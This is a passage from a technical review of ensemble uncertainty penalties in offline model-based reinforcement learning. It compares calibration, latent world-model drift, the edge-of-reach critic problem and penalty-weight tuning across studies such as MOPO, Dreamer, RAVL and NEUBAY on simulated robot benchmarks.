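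Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast horizon on nine episodes, applied them to the tenth, and repeated this until every episode had served as the test. For the released model, one-standard-deviation coverage then came within ten percentage points of 68% at all six horizons tested. Two-standard-deviation coverage was still too low, at 84% instead of 95% over 100 steps, and the errors outside this range are the large ones that are most important for a safeguard to anticipate.

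Singh's explanation is that the errors have heavy tails, with more extreme values than a normal distribution, so a multiplier that fits the typical error is too small for the extreme ones. The evidence for this is not entirely consistent. An earlier test in the same project found no heavy tails at any horizon, but Singh later withdrew the conclusion that the errors were normal. Coverage at two standard deviations falls short whichever explanation is right.

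The correction was less reliable for episodes that the model had never seen. Singh tested it on the new ensembles in 180 combinations of multiplier, held-out data and horizon, and coverage was close enough to the target in only 72. Coverage over 100 steps was 67% when the same ensembles were pooled, which is almost exactly right, but such an average can hide ranges that are too wide on some episodes and too narrow on others. Multipliers fitted to one model also failed to transfer to another, so a user would have to refit them after every retraining.

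Another obstacle in offline reinforcement learning is that the recordings come from the old policy, so they cannot be used to check whether the ratio of error to spread is different in the states that a new policy visits.

### What one penalty weight can correct

A larger λ can compensate when the spread understates the true error by a constant factor. If the true error were always 6.6 times the spread, a user could find the right λ by trying out policies, without measuring coverage.

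A factor that changes along the rollout is harder to correct. Suppose two steps both have a spread of 0.01, but the error is 0.066 at the first and 0.42 at the second, in line with the multipliers at one step and at 368 steps. If λ is set to fit the first step, the second gets less than a sixth of the penalty it needs. Setting λ to fit the second gives the first more than six times the penalty it needs, which could discourage useful behaviour that the model predicts fairly well.

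The long-horizon multipliers may exaggerate this problem for RWM-U's policies. MOPO's theorem requires the penalty to cover the next step's error from the current imagined state, not the drift accumulated since the rollout began, and Singh accepts that a growing ratio is not a failure at that task. Policy training also uses rollouts that Singh did not test, which follow one ensemble member in each imagined environment instead of feeding back the average. The one-step factor of 6.6 is therefore more relevant to the penalty than the factors of 31 or 42, but it is unknown whether it stays constant deeper into an imagined rollout. Measuring this would require replaying the imagined states in a simulator, as Lu and colleagues did with Hopper.

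The growth may also matter less than it seems, since Singh found in another test that rescaling the spread by horizon did not change the order of the cumulative penalties. But policy training weighs penalties against rewards, so the size of the penalties matters as well as their order. In RWM-U's simulations, halving or doubling the best λ spoiled the policy. If the scale of the penalties were wrong by a factor that varied this much between familiar and unfamiliar states, it could do comparable harm without changing the ranking.

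Singh trained no policies, and so did not measure how much the poor calibration harms a policy's performance. A simpler test would have compared the penalty with the model's error in predicted return, but this was not possible with the released recordings. The reward depends on how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity, and the recordings do not include the commands.

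## Long rollouts and models that predict in a latent space

RWM-U predicts 45 physical quantities, but a robot that sees through a camera has no such list. A latent world model first compresses each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The predictions and the ensemble's disagreement exist only in this latent space. In the main model that *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) examined, a 64 × 64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers and the latent state contains 230. Training determines what those 230 numbers represent, so a small distance in latent space may correspond to a serious physical error.

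Rafailov and colleagues applied the disagreement penalty in latent space with LOMPO. They carry over MOPO's guarantee by assuming that the latent state contains everything needed to predict the future, and then, as MOPO does, replace the required error bound with a heuristic. The ensemble members share one encoder, which makes their predictions comparable but prevents them from disagreeing about anything the encoder has discarded. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains an ensemble of latent predictors on offline data and uses its disagreement to constrain a robot's actions for safety.

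### Fifty steps of imagination

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement tracks the error that builds up over a long latent rollout. They used the model from Dreamer, a widely used method that trains a policy on imagined latent states. While the robot is running, each new image corrects the latent state, but during imagination the model has no images and continues from its own predictions.

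They trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies), with five random seeds per task and a million steps of interaction each. They repeated everything with a version of the model whose latent state is partly discrete. Alongside each model, they trained five networks to predict the next latent state, and measured disagreement by how much the five predicted distributions differed.

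To measure the true error, they also trained a decoder that turns a latent state back into the robot's physical state. They ran each imagined action sequence in the simulator from the same starting point and measured the average distance between the decoded body positions and those in the simulator. For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each start, for a total of 500 per task in each group across the trained models.

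From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low and steady while the error in body positions grew. The error also grew from unfamiliar starts, but disagreement began high and quickly fell to the familiar level. Disagreement therefore reflected the unusual start but not the growth in error that followed. Berger and colleagues present these results as curves and give no correlation coefficient.

A poor decoder is unlikely to be the main cause. When the model received a new image at every step, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starts, and the error from unfamiliar starts fell as images came in. The decoder could still be less accurate on imagined states than on states corrected by images.

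For unfamiliar starts, Berger and colleagues selected the states with the highest disagreement. This selection partly explains the high initial value, and disagreement would probably fall somewhat afterwards even if the model had no flaw. The result for familiar starts is more convincing, because selecting the states with the lowest disagreement would, if anything, make it rise later.

### Drift towards familiar states

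Berger and colleagues propose that the model pulls its imagined trajectories towards latent states that were common in training. They call these regions attractors.

1. The rollout starts with the cheetah pitched so far forward that few training examples resemble it. The ensemble members disagree.
2. Most of the transitions in training came from ordinary running, so the model predicts a next latent state slightly closer to ordinary running. Over several steps, the imagined cheetah recovers its stride.
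3. In the simulator, the same actions tip the cheetah onto its back.
4. The imagined cheetah is now in a region with plenty of data. The members agree, and each new prediction may be correct for a cheetah that really is running.
5. The model predicts the reward for running, which the fallen cheetah does not earn.

The evidence for the pull is mostly visual. Berger and colleagues projected latent states into two dimensions, drew the typical direction of movement at each point, and overlaid rollouts from the best training run for each task. The unfamiliar rollouts joined the main flows. By contrast, the predictions of an ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's physical state became unstable after an unfamiliar start. They describe these findings as observations, not as definitive. They suspect the pull comes from how latent models learn to compress. If so, a better uncertainty estimate would not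 be enough to fix it.

The reward measurements are more systematic. Over 5,000 rollouts per task from random starts, the model consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, which is the kind of error that leads to model exploitation. Its reward predictions were accurate when it received a new image at every step.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) gives an example from another type of latent model. By step 17 of an imagined walk through a maze, the agent was in a part that it never visits in reality, yet the latent state still looked plausible. The paper tested a detector, not an ensemble, trained on real transitions to judge whether a predicted state could follow from the current one. The detector separated larger from smaller one-step errors with an AUC of 0.80 in one environment and 0.69 in the maze. A second detector, which checked whether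 the prediction was consistent with the action taken, scored 0.49 in the first environment, no better than guessing. The paper also points out that no correction method can recognise an error that leads to another valid future, because the predicted state is itself valid.

### Whether accumulated error is the right test

A growing gap between imagination and reality does not prove that disagreement misjudged any single step. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one latent step, and let L be the most by which it can multiply an existing difference between two latent states. If the error after k steps is eₖ, then

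eₖ₊₁ ≤ L × eₖ + ε,

so the error after k steps is at most ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses a theorem of this kind to separate three cases. With ε = 0.01 and 50 steps, the limit is about 0.10 if L = 0.9, 0.50 if L = 1 and 11.6 if L = 1.1. A one-step disagreement of 0.01 throughout could be accurate in all three.

MOPO subtracts its penalty at every step, so the total penalty grows with the length of the rollout even when disagreement stays flat. Berger and colleagues did not measure the true one-step error along their imagined rollouts or compare the total penalty with the total overestimate of reward, so their results do not directly show that a penalty would be too small.

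But the proposed pull towards familiar states does give a reason to expect that. Suppose the model moves two latent states from 1.0 apart to 0.9 apart, when the real dynamics would keep them 1.0 apart. At least one of the two predictions must then be wrong by 0.05 or more. The pull is therefore a one-step error, and a penalty can detect it only if the ensemble members disagree about it. Since they all learn from the same data, they may all learn the same pull.

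### Ranking errors near the data and far from it

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) used shorter rollouts and rank correlations. It tested uncertainty on the running cheetah, with predictions five simulator steps ahead. One family of models, PreJEPA, consisted of five predictors trained from different random starts on top of the same frozen image network. Vakalis measured how far the five disagreed and how far their predictions were from the image features that the simulator produced.

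When the situations came from a policy trained for the task, which kept them close to the training data, ρ was 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When they came from random actions, ρ was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080). Under the same joint-normal assumption as before, ranking by disagreement would order about 75% of random pairs correctly in the first case and 51% in the second.

A follow-up test varied the starting state and the later actions separately, and the ranking got worse as either moved away from the task policy's behaviour. This is worrying for an offline method, but random actions are an extreme case, and a policy in training would usually depart from the data less abruptly.

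PreJEPA also showed some signs of the drift that Berger and colleagues describe. For all five predictors, under both kinds of behaviour, the imagined outcomes were less varied than the real ones, closer to the training data, and farther from the trajectories the simulator produced. But the results did not meet the combined criterion for an attractor set in advance by Vakalis, who declines to use the attractor account to explain them.

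### Adding distance from the data

If disagreement fails far from the data, one possible remedy is to combine it with a measure of distance. Vakalis converted disagreement to a percentile and took the equally weighted average of that percentile and a score for distance from the training data in feature space. For PreJEPA, this raised the overall ρ by 0.024 (interval 0.009 to 0.040).

Vakalis then applied the formula, without further changes, to two other model families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. TD-MPC2 learns its latent space partly from the task's reward, while LeWorldModel learns from video with no information about the task. Each test used three independently trained models, with starting states and actions at varying distances from the task policy's behaviour.

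| Score | ρ with error, TD-MPC2 | ρ with error, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |
| Equal-weight combination | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Change from adding distance | −0.020 (−0.028 to −0.010) | −0.028 (−0.050 to −0.007) |

The combination of disagreement and distance did slightly worse than disagreement alone in both tests, and in each of the three LeWorldModel runs. A plausible reason is that the formula gives distance half the weight even where it is a much weaker signal. The losses are about as small as the earlier gain, and they concern one formula on one task. SUMO, which also compares the predicted next state with recorded outcomes, beat two ensemble scores on the D4RL robots. The losses here show that a correction tuned on one kind of model does not necessarily help on another.

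Disagreement remained useful in the same table, where it would order about 79% of random pairs correctly for TD-MPC2 and 64% for LeWorldModel. Both figures pool cases near the data with cases far from it, so they cannot show whether the ranking also collapsed in the far cases, as it did for PreJEPA.

### Small latent errors with large physical effects

Another part of Vakalis's study shows why latent error can be a poor guide to physical error. It applied the same torque changes in the simulator and in LeWorldModel, and compared their effects on the cheetah's speed five steps later. The predicted change in the latent features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But the part of that change that encodes speed was almost unrelated to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. All three models predicted the effect on speed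 less accurately than assuming the torque changes had no effect.

The cheetah earns its reward for forward speed, so an error confined to a few latent directions could badly mislead a policy even when total latent error was modest. Disagreement summed over all the features may also miss such an error. The severe form of this failure appeared in none of the five PreJEPA predictors, which instead underestimated the effect of the torques, and in one of three LeWorldModel runs on a task of spinning an object with a finger. Every model that passed the preliminary checks in these tests still made reliable errors.

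*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li et al., 2026) describes a related problem in planners that use a latent model to choose between actions. The study compared 300 candidate action sequences from each starting state and split the model's error into a part common to all the candidates and a part that differed between them. Overrating every sequence by the same amount, for example, does not change which one the planner chooses. The common part made up most of the error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed improved the physical ranking of the actions more than correcting only the common part did, even though it left a larger total latent error. An uncertainty score that tracked total error perfectly could therefore mainly reflect the less harmful part. In a separate test on two tasks, however, correcting the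 common part gave better results.

### Why the correlations differ

These results look hard to square with the correlations on low-dimensional physical states, but the tests ask different questions.

| Test | What counts as error | Steps ahead | How close to the data | Result for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' simulator replay | Next physical state | 1, measured at each imagined step | Policies that exploit the model | ρ of 0.61 (HalfCheetah) and 0.79 (Hopper) for the best score |
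| *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* | Accumulated error in physical state | Up to 100 | Recorded actions | ρ of 0.90 |
| Vakalis, PreJEPA | Image features | 5 | Task policy | ρ of 0.68 |
| Vakalis, PreJEPA | Image features | 5 | Random actions | ρ of 0.03 |
| Berger and colleagues | Accumulated error in decoded body positions | Up to 50 | Familiar and unfamiliar starts | Does not follow the growing error |

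Rollout length alone does not explain the difference. The robot model in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* ran for longer than Dreamer's, and disagreement still ranked its accumulated errors well, although disagreement did not grow in proportion to them. That model works directly with physical quantities and followed recorded actions, so it had less opportunity to drift into a different but familiar situation. Within PreJEPA, distance from the data seems to matter more than rollout length, since the correlation almost vanished away from the data while the models and horizon stayed the same. Yet the policies in Lu et al. also left the data, and the correlations there remained moderate. A learned latent space may make distance more damaging, but no study has compared physical and latent models on the same task, with the same policies and definition of error.

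The findings can also coexist because they rest on different statistical comparisons. Berger and colleagues averaged disagreement and error over many rollouts at each step, which shows whether the two rise together over time, but not whether the rollouts with more disagreement at, say, step 30 had larger errors. Vakalis's correlations compare cases at a fixed horizon, so they test this second relationship but not growth over time. In the quadruped model, disagreement distinguished whole rollouts from one another better than it distinguished moments within a rollout. A latent ensemble could likewise distinguish rollouts well but miss the gradual build-up that Berger and colleagues found.

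### Offline policies trained with a latent penalty

Neither Berger and colleagues nor Vakalis trained an offline policy with a disagreement penalty. Dreamer collected new data throughout training, so a policy that exploited a flaw in the model would soon have produced real experience to correct it. Vakalis tested already trained models and did not measure whether better error ranking leads to better behaviour.

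Existing offline results show that the penalty can help a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues compared LOMPO with a similar latent method that has no penalty. Across 11 simulated datasets, LOMPO's normalised scores averaged 80 and the unpenalised method's averaged 37. Most of the difference comes from a few tasks. With a robot hand turning a pen, LOMPO scored between 83 and 96, while the other method never exceeded 6. But on one dataset of a claw turning a screw, both scored about 72. On a real robot arm, LOMPO closed a drawer in 19 of 25 attempts and the unpenalised method in none.

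The benefit depends on keeping rollouts short, at least on some tasks. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, adapted Dreamer to offline data with a penalty based on the disagreement of seven latent predictors. They used rollouts of five steps instead of the usual 15. Using 15 steps lowered the average score over five Walker datasets from 33.6 to 21.9, but over five Cheetah datasets only from 26.4 to 25.3. With two steps, the averages were 32.0 and 23.9. Lu and colleagues think that policies exploit the model at longer horizons despite the penalty, because no new data arrive to correct the model's errors.

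That is consistent with a penalty that shrinks as a rollout drifts into familiar latent states, but also with a penalty weight that was too low for longer rollouts. Their ensemble also predicts only the random part of the latent state, while the one in *Biased Dreams* predicts the memory that the model carries from step to step. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to replay the 15-step rollouts in the simulator and measure the error at each step.

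## Experiments that replace the estimate or the model with the truth

Researchers can use a simulator to test more directly whether an uncertainty penalty improves a policy by detecting the model's errors, which a correlation between uncertainty and error can't show. They can compute the penalty from the true error, or replace the learned model with the simulator, and measure how the policy's performance changes.

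### Penalising the true error

When Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, they tested a version that replaced the uncertainty estimate with the true error, setting the penalty to the distance between the predicted and true next states. They regarded this version as the upper limit of what their approach could achieve. They compared it with MOPO's usual penalty, no penalty, and a disagreement penalty, defined as the largest distance between one ensemble member's mean and the average of all the means.

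Two of the four tasks use D4RL's medium-replay data. The other two, which *COMBO* later reused, are making HalfCheetah jump and making Ant, a four-legged robot, run at an angle. A good policy for these two has to go outside the data. The table gives average returns with three random seeds before the slash and six after it. The figures without a penalty were the same both times.

| Source of the penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | HalfCheetah jump | Ant at 30 degrees |
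|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model error | 7,092 / 6,984 | Not available | 3,949 / 3,819 | Not available |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 6,418 / 6,406 | 1,964 / 1,916 | 4,141 / 4,017 | 2,502 / 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,405 / 6,449 | 2,009 / 1,924 | 3,763 / 3,577 | 1,414 / 2,256 |
| No penalty | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, using the true error as the penalty raised the return by about a tenth, while the two estimated penalties did no better than no penalty, so a more accurate estimate could have helped a little. On the jumping task, MOPO's heuristic scored slightly higher than the true error both times.

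Yu and colleagues interpret the small gaps as a sign that their uncertainty estimate works well, but the gaps may be small because the task doesn't require an accurate error signal. The result could also reflect how they defined the error, since distance between states only approximates the effect on future return, and a λ that suits one score may not suit another.

The penalty mattered far more on the two tasks that require generalisation. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tasks place greater demands on both the model and the uncertainty estimate. On Ant, MOPO scored about 2,500, compared with 19 without the penalty. The size of the effect on the jumping task is less certain, because the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 5,625. An unpenalised version that also removed a limit on how sharply the networks' predictions can change averaged 2,971.

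The form of the penalty mattered less than whether there was one. On the jumping task, averaging the ensemble members' predicted standard deviations scored 4,166, while taking the largest scored 4,141. Penalising disagreement between members worked as well as penalising predicted variance on the D4RL data. It did worse on the generalisation tasks, but most of the gap on Ant disappeared with six seeds.

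*COMBO* found that MOPO's score predicted the true error poorly on these same two tasks. MOPO's policies still beat the best episode in the data, with returns of 4,017 against 1,809 for jumping and 2,531 against 2,312 for Ant. A penalty can evidently be very useful without matching the error closely.

COMBO did better still, at 5,309 and 2,777. It lowers the critic's estimates of future return for imagined states and actions relative to those for recorded ones, rather than penalising uncertainty. Its advantage may come from avoiding MOPO's inaccurate uncertainty score, as *COMBO* suggests, or from correcting the critic.

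### A perfect model and failed policies

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found evidence for that second possibility in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and kept the rest of the training procedure, including the short rollouts from states in the dataset. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so they set every uncertainty penalty to zero. According to MOPO's theory, this should produce an optimal policy.

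The table compares MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method at the time, with RAVL, a remedy Sims and colleagues propose. RAVL restrains the critic and does not penalise model uncertainty. All scores are normalised averages over six seeds.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
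| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
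| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

With a perfect model, MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. On Hopper's medium-expert data it went from nearly the best score in the table to little better than random actions. HalfCheetah mostly escaped. One possible reason is rollout length, since the RAVL runs used five-step rollouts on HalfCheetah and single steps on these Hopper and Walker2d datasets. (The paper gives the same true-dynamics result, 72.2 ± 4.1, for two of the HalfCheetah datasets, so one of them may be a copying error.)

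Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's on Walker2d's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as they gave the simulator's predictions more weight, even though they tried values of λ from 1 to 200 for the intermediate models. Model error cannot have caused this failure, because the failure appeared as the error was removed.

### How an accurate model can mislead the critic

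The explanation lies in how the critic learns. For each transition, training moves its estimate at the current state towards

r + γ × the critic's own estimate at the next state.

This is sound as long as training also corrects the estimate at the next state at some point. Short rollouts can prevent that.

In a hypothetical example, an agent moves along a line by up to one metre per action. Every record in the dataset starts at position 0, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends there. With γ = 0.99, staying at position 0 forever has a discounted return of 100. Each imagined rollout lasts two steps, so the agent can reach position 2 only at the end of a rollout.

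1. Position 2 enters the training data as a next state, but no rollout continues from it. Its true value is 99, because the agent could walk back. The untrained critic happens to guess 150.
2. Training sets the value of moving from 1 to 2 at 0.99 × 150 = 148.5, and the value of moving from 0 to 1 at 0.99 × 148.5 = 147.
3. Since 147 is more than 100, the policy learns to leave position 0 and head for position 2.
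4. The agent never acts from position 2, so it never finds out that the guess was wrong. The critic is a single network, so raising its estimates at 0 and 1 can also raise the one at 2, and the cycle repeats.

Every prediction the model made here was correct. Sims and colleagues call position 2 an edge-of-reach state, a state that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but none can reach earlier. They show that an error of ε in its value adds γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t of a k-step rollout. With five-step rollouts, 96% of the error is added to the estimate at the first step.

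Model-free offline methods have long struggled with critics that overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Model-based methods were supposed to avoid this problem because the agent can simulate those actions with a dynamics model, but it can do so only from states where a rollout has steps left.

### Correcting 0.4% of the states

Sims and colleagues tested the explanation in a two-dimensional world where the next position is the current position plus the action. They gave the algorithm the exact dynamics and ten-step rollouts, while full episodes lasted 30 steps. The policy improved at first, then began to move toward states the critic had not been trained on. By the end, it went to an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward.

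The researchers then repeated the training with correct values supplied only at the edge-of-reach states. These were just 0.4% of the states that came up in training, but correcting them completely solved the problem. This is strong evidence that wrong values at those states caused the problem, though it comes from an environment simple enough for the researchers to know the correct values.

For the D4RL robots, the evidence is less direct. When Sims and colleagues trained on Walker2d's medium-expert data with a learned model and no penalty, the critic's estimates rose past 10¹⁰. The imagined rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as under the true dynamics, and stayed below 10. With γ = 0.99, rewards below 10 can't give any state a value above 1,000, so neither the imagined rewards nor errors in the predicted next states could justify the critic's estimates.

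This argument explains the runaway estimates. It does not rule out that model error also did harm, since the average reward can look right while some predictions are badly wrong.

### Disagreement about values

RAVL trains several critics, usually ten, and builds each training target from the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to be similar at states where all the critics were trained and to differ at states where none were. If three critics give position 2 values of 150, 90 and 60, the target uses 60, and the agent stays where it is. In the two-dimensional world, the estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

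RAVL still relies on an ensemble, but its members are critics that disagree about future return instead of the next state. With the learned model and no penalty for model uncertainty, it averaged 93.8, less than three points below MOBILE. Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics raised the average by only two points. For those runs, Sims and colleagues retuned the setting that controls how strongly training makes the critics differ. The corresponding setting in the older methods, λ, has no effect under the true dynamics because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

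The small gain from perfect dynamics suggests that, with the critic under control and rollouts of at most five steps, model error hurts performance only slightly on these nine datasets, so detecting that error with an uncertainty estimate can help only a little. Some individual changes were larger than the average. The true dynamics added 15 points on Walker2d's medium data and 11 on Hopper's, and took away 12 on Walker2d's medium-expert data.

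Sims and colleagues argue that the older penalties worked so well because they addressed the edge-of-reach problem by accident. Model uncertainty and the chance of meeting an edge-of-reach state both tend to be higher far from the dataset. Subtracting reward there discourages the policy from heading toward such states, whether or not the model is wrong.

To support this, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance among RAVL's critics. The linear correlation was 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium, so a straight line accounts for at most 24% of the variation. In Lu and colleagues' replay test, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and squared model error was 0.48 on Hopper and 0.42 on HalfCheetah. The datasets and policies differ, so the comparison is rough, but on Hopper, at least, the penalty seems to indicate unreliable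 values about as well as unreliable predictions.

### Why policy scores are weak evidence

A high benchmark score therefore does not show that a penalty detected model error, because the penalty could instead have kept the policy away from states whose values the critic had never learned. It could do that even if it misjudged the size of the errors, or even their ranking, as long as it was large in roughly the right places.

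The same caution applies to comparisons between uncertainty measures. If much of a penalty's benefit comes through the critic, it is unsurprising that SUMO's gains in error correlation and in policy score did not coincide. A low policy score can also have causes other than poor uncertainty estimates, which weakens *COMBO*'s suggestion that MOPO scored lower because its estimates were poor.

The failure under true dynamics is a finding about short rollouts, which MOPO and most of its successors use, so Sims and colleagues go too far in extending it to all existing penalty methods. They include MOReL because its penalty would also vanish under the true dynamics. But Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that MOReL supports rollouts of up to 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, an error in the value 500 steps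 ahead contributes less than 1% of its size to the first estimate. MOReL's HALT state also attaches a fixed penalty to uncertain regions, so the critic does not have to estimate values beyond them.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a method with no uncertainty penalty that relies on long rollouts to keep the critic's estimates under control. They trained an ensemble of 100 models and drew one at random for each rollout. The policy has a memory of what it has observed, so it can adapt to whichever model it is in, and later to the real environment.

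A rollout still stops when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, which by default is the highest disagreement found in the dataset. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 83.6 for the best method with explicit caution and 70.3 for MOPO. Ni and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped sooner.

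| Threshold, as a percentile of disagreement in the dataset | Average score on D4RL locomotion |
|---|---|
| 100 (the maximum) | 80.1 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 |
| 99 | 45.1 |
| 90 | 22.5 |

With a stricter threshold, the critic's estimates rose far above the returns that the policies earned, and performance collapsed. At the lowest threshold, the score was 5 or less on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks. This suggests that model error was not the main danger, because if it were, a stricter threshold should have made training safer. Longer rollouts rely less on the critic's estimate and more on rewards from the model. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout is discounted to 95% of its value after five steps and to about 8% after 256 steps.

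This result supports Sims and colleagues' account with a different algorithm and learned models. It doesn't show that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary, because all four settings keep some threshold and the comparison doesn't test removing it. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error accumulated along the rollouts, which suggests that the threshold does cut off some bad predictions.

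Ni and colleagues also tried adding a penalty back. They divided disagreement by its average in the dataset so that a given penalty weight λ would have roughly the same effect across datasets. The average score was 79.8 with λ = 0.04 and 80.4 with λ = 0.2, almost the same as with no penalty, but 57.4 with λ = 5. The effect varied widely between datasets. On Hopper's medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, while on four maze tasks even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. The Hopper result shows that long rollouts do not always make a penalty unnecessary, but it does not show whether the penalty helped by detecting the model's errors or by restraining the critic.

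Smaller ensembles did worse, averaging 71.6 with 20 models and 65.9 with five. In NEUBAY, the ensemble also supplies the range of possible environments in which the policy trains, so a larger one could help even if its disagreement predicted error no better. These scores are therefore not clear evidence that better uncertainty estimates produce better policies.

### Where model error does the damage

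Sims and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the benchmark. They say the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the main offline benchmarks because the dynamics models there are highly accurate. Elsewhere, they expect it to occur together with model error, which they regard as a separate problem. Where model error is significant, they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty.

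Model exploitation and the edge-of-reach problem differ in the return a policy gets inside the model. A policy that exploits model error gets a high return there and a low one in reality. A policy that seeks edge-of-reach states can do badly even in a perfect model, although its critic predicts a high return. By this test, the quadruped in Li, Krause and Hutter's experiments had a problem with model error, since its weakly penalised policies did well only inside the model. The rollouts were also 100 steps long, so the critic's value estimate at the final step kept only about 37% of its weight if γ was 0.99.

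For image-based tasks, Sims and colleagues added RAVL to an offline version of Dreamer. They kept the existing penalty on disagreement between latent predictors because a weight of 10 gave better results than a weight of zero. The combination averaged 37.6 over eight datasets, compared with 35.5 for the penalty without RAVL, but this difference is well within the variation between seeds.

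## Penalty weight and tuning with access to the real environment

An uncertainty penalty helps only if its weight, λ, suits the task. Researchers usually choose λ by training policies with several values, running them in the real environment and keeping the best. Offline learning is meant to avoid this interaction, and the published score then reflects the tuning as well as the uncertainty estimate.

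### Why a perfect ranking still needs a weight

Take Hopper's ordinary stride and untested kick again, with predicted rewards of 3.0 and 4.0 and uncertainties of 0.09 and 0.6. Counting only the immediate reward, the two penalised rewards are equal when

3.0 − 0.09λ = 4.0 − 0.6λ,

which gives λ ≈ 1.96. Training favours the kick below that value and the stride above it. If another ensemble produced scores ten times smaller but in the same order, the preference would flip at λ ≈ 19.6 instead. The ranking does not show which side of that point is correct, because the answer depends on how much return the kick would really cost.

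A third action can make the problem impossible to solve by tuning λ alone. Suppose the model also predicts 3.5 for a sprint, with an uncertainty of 0.4. This prediction is a little off, but the robot would earn about 3.5 by sprinting, whereas the kick would make it fall. The uncertainty scores rank the three errors correctly, and the sprint is the best choice.

| λ | Stride | Sprint | Kick | Preferred action |
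|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 3.10 | 3.40 | Kick |
| 2 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 2.80 | Stride |
| 3 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 2.20 | Stride |

No value of the penalty weight λ selects the sprint, because the sprint beats the kick only if λ is above 2.5 and beats the stride only if λ is below about 1.6. The uncertainty scores are in the right order, but the gaps between them are the wrong relative sizes. Changing λ can't correct this because it multiplies every gap by the same factor.

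### What a wider search found

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues set MOPO's λ and rollout length h each to either 1 or 5. Lu and colleagues searched much more widely with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier settings to choose which to try next. Their stated search space covered all six uncertainty scores, λ from 1 to 100, rollouts of 1 to 50 steps and ensembles of up to 15 models. They left the rest of MOPO almost unchanged.

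| Dataset | MOPO's score | Score after the search | Uncertainty score selected | λ | h | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 32.7 | 31.7 | Ensemble standard deviation | 6.64 | 12 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 52.8 | 58.0 | Ensemble variance | 0.96 | 37 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 46.5 | 45.7 | Ensemble variance | 5.92 | 6 | 12 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.6 | 104.2 | Largest predicted variance | 4.56 | 5 | 7 |
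| Hopper random | 4.2 | 12.1 | Ensemble standard deviation | 4.46 | 47 | 6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 66.7 | 90.8 | Largest predicted variance | 5.90 | 5 | 7 |
| Hopper medium | 17.3 | 69.3 | Ensemble standard deviation | 37.28 | 42 | 7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 24.9 | 105.8 | Largest predicted variance | 39.08 | 43 | 12 |
| Walker2d random | 13.6 | 21.7 | Ensemble variance | 0.21 | 12 | 10 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 37.6 | 65.8 | Ensemble standard deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 13 |
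| Walker2d medium | −0.1 | 79.7 | Ensemble standard deviation | 5.28 | 14 | 8 |
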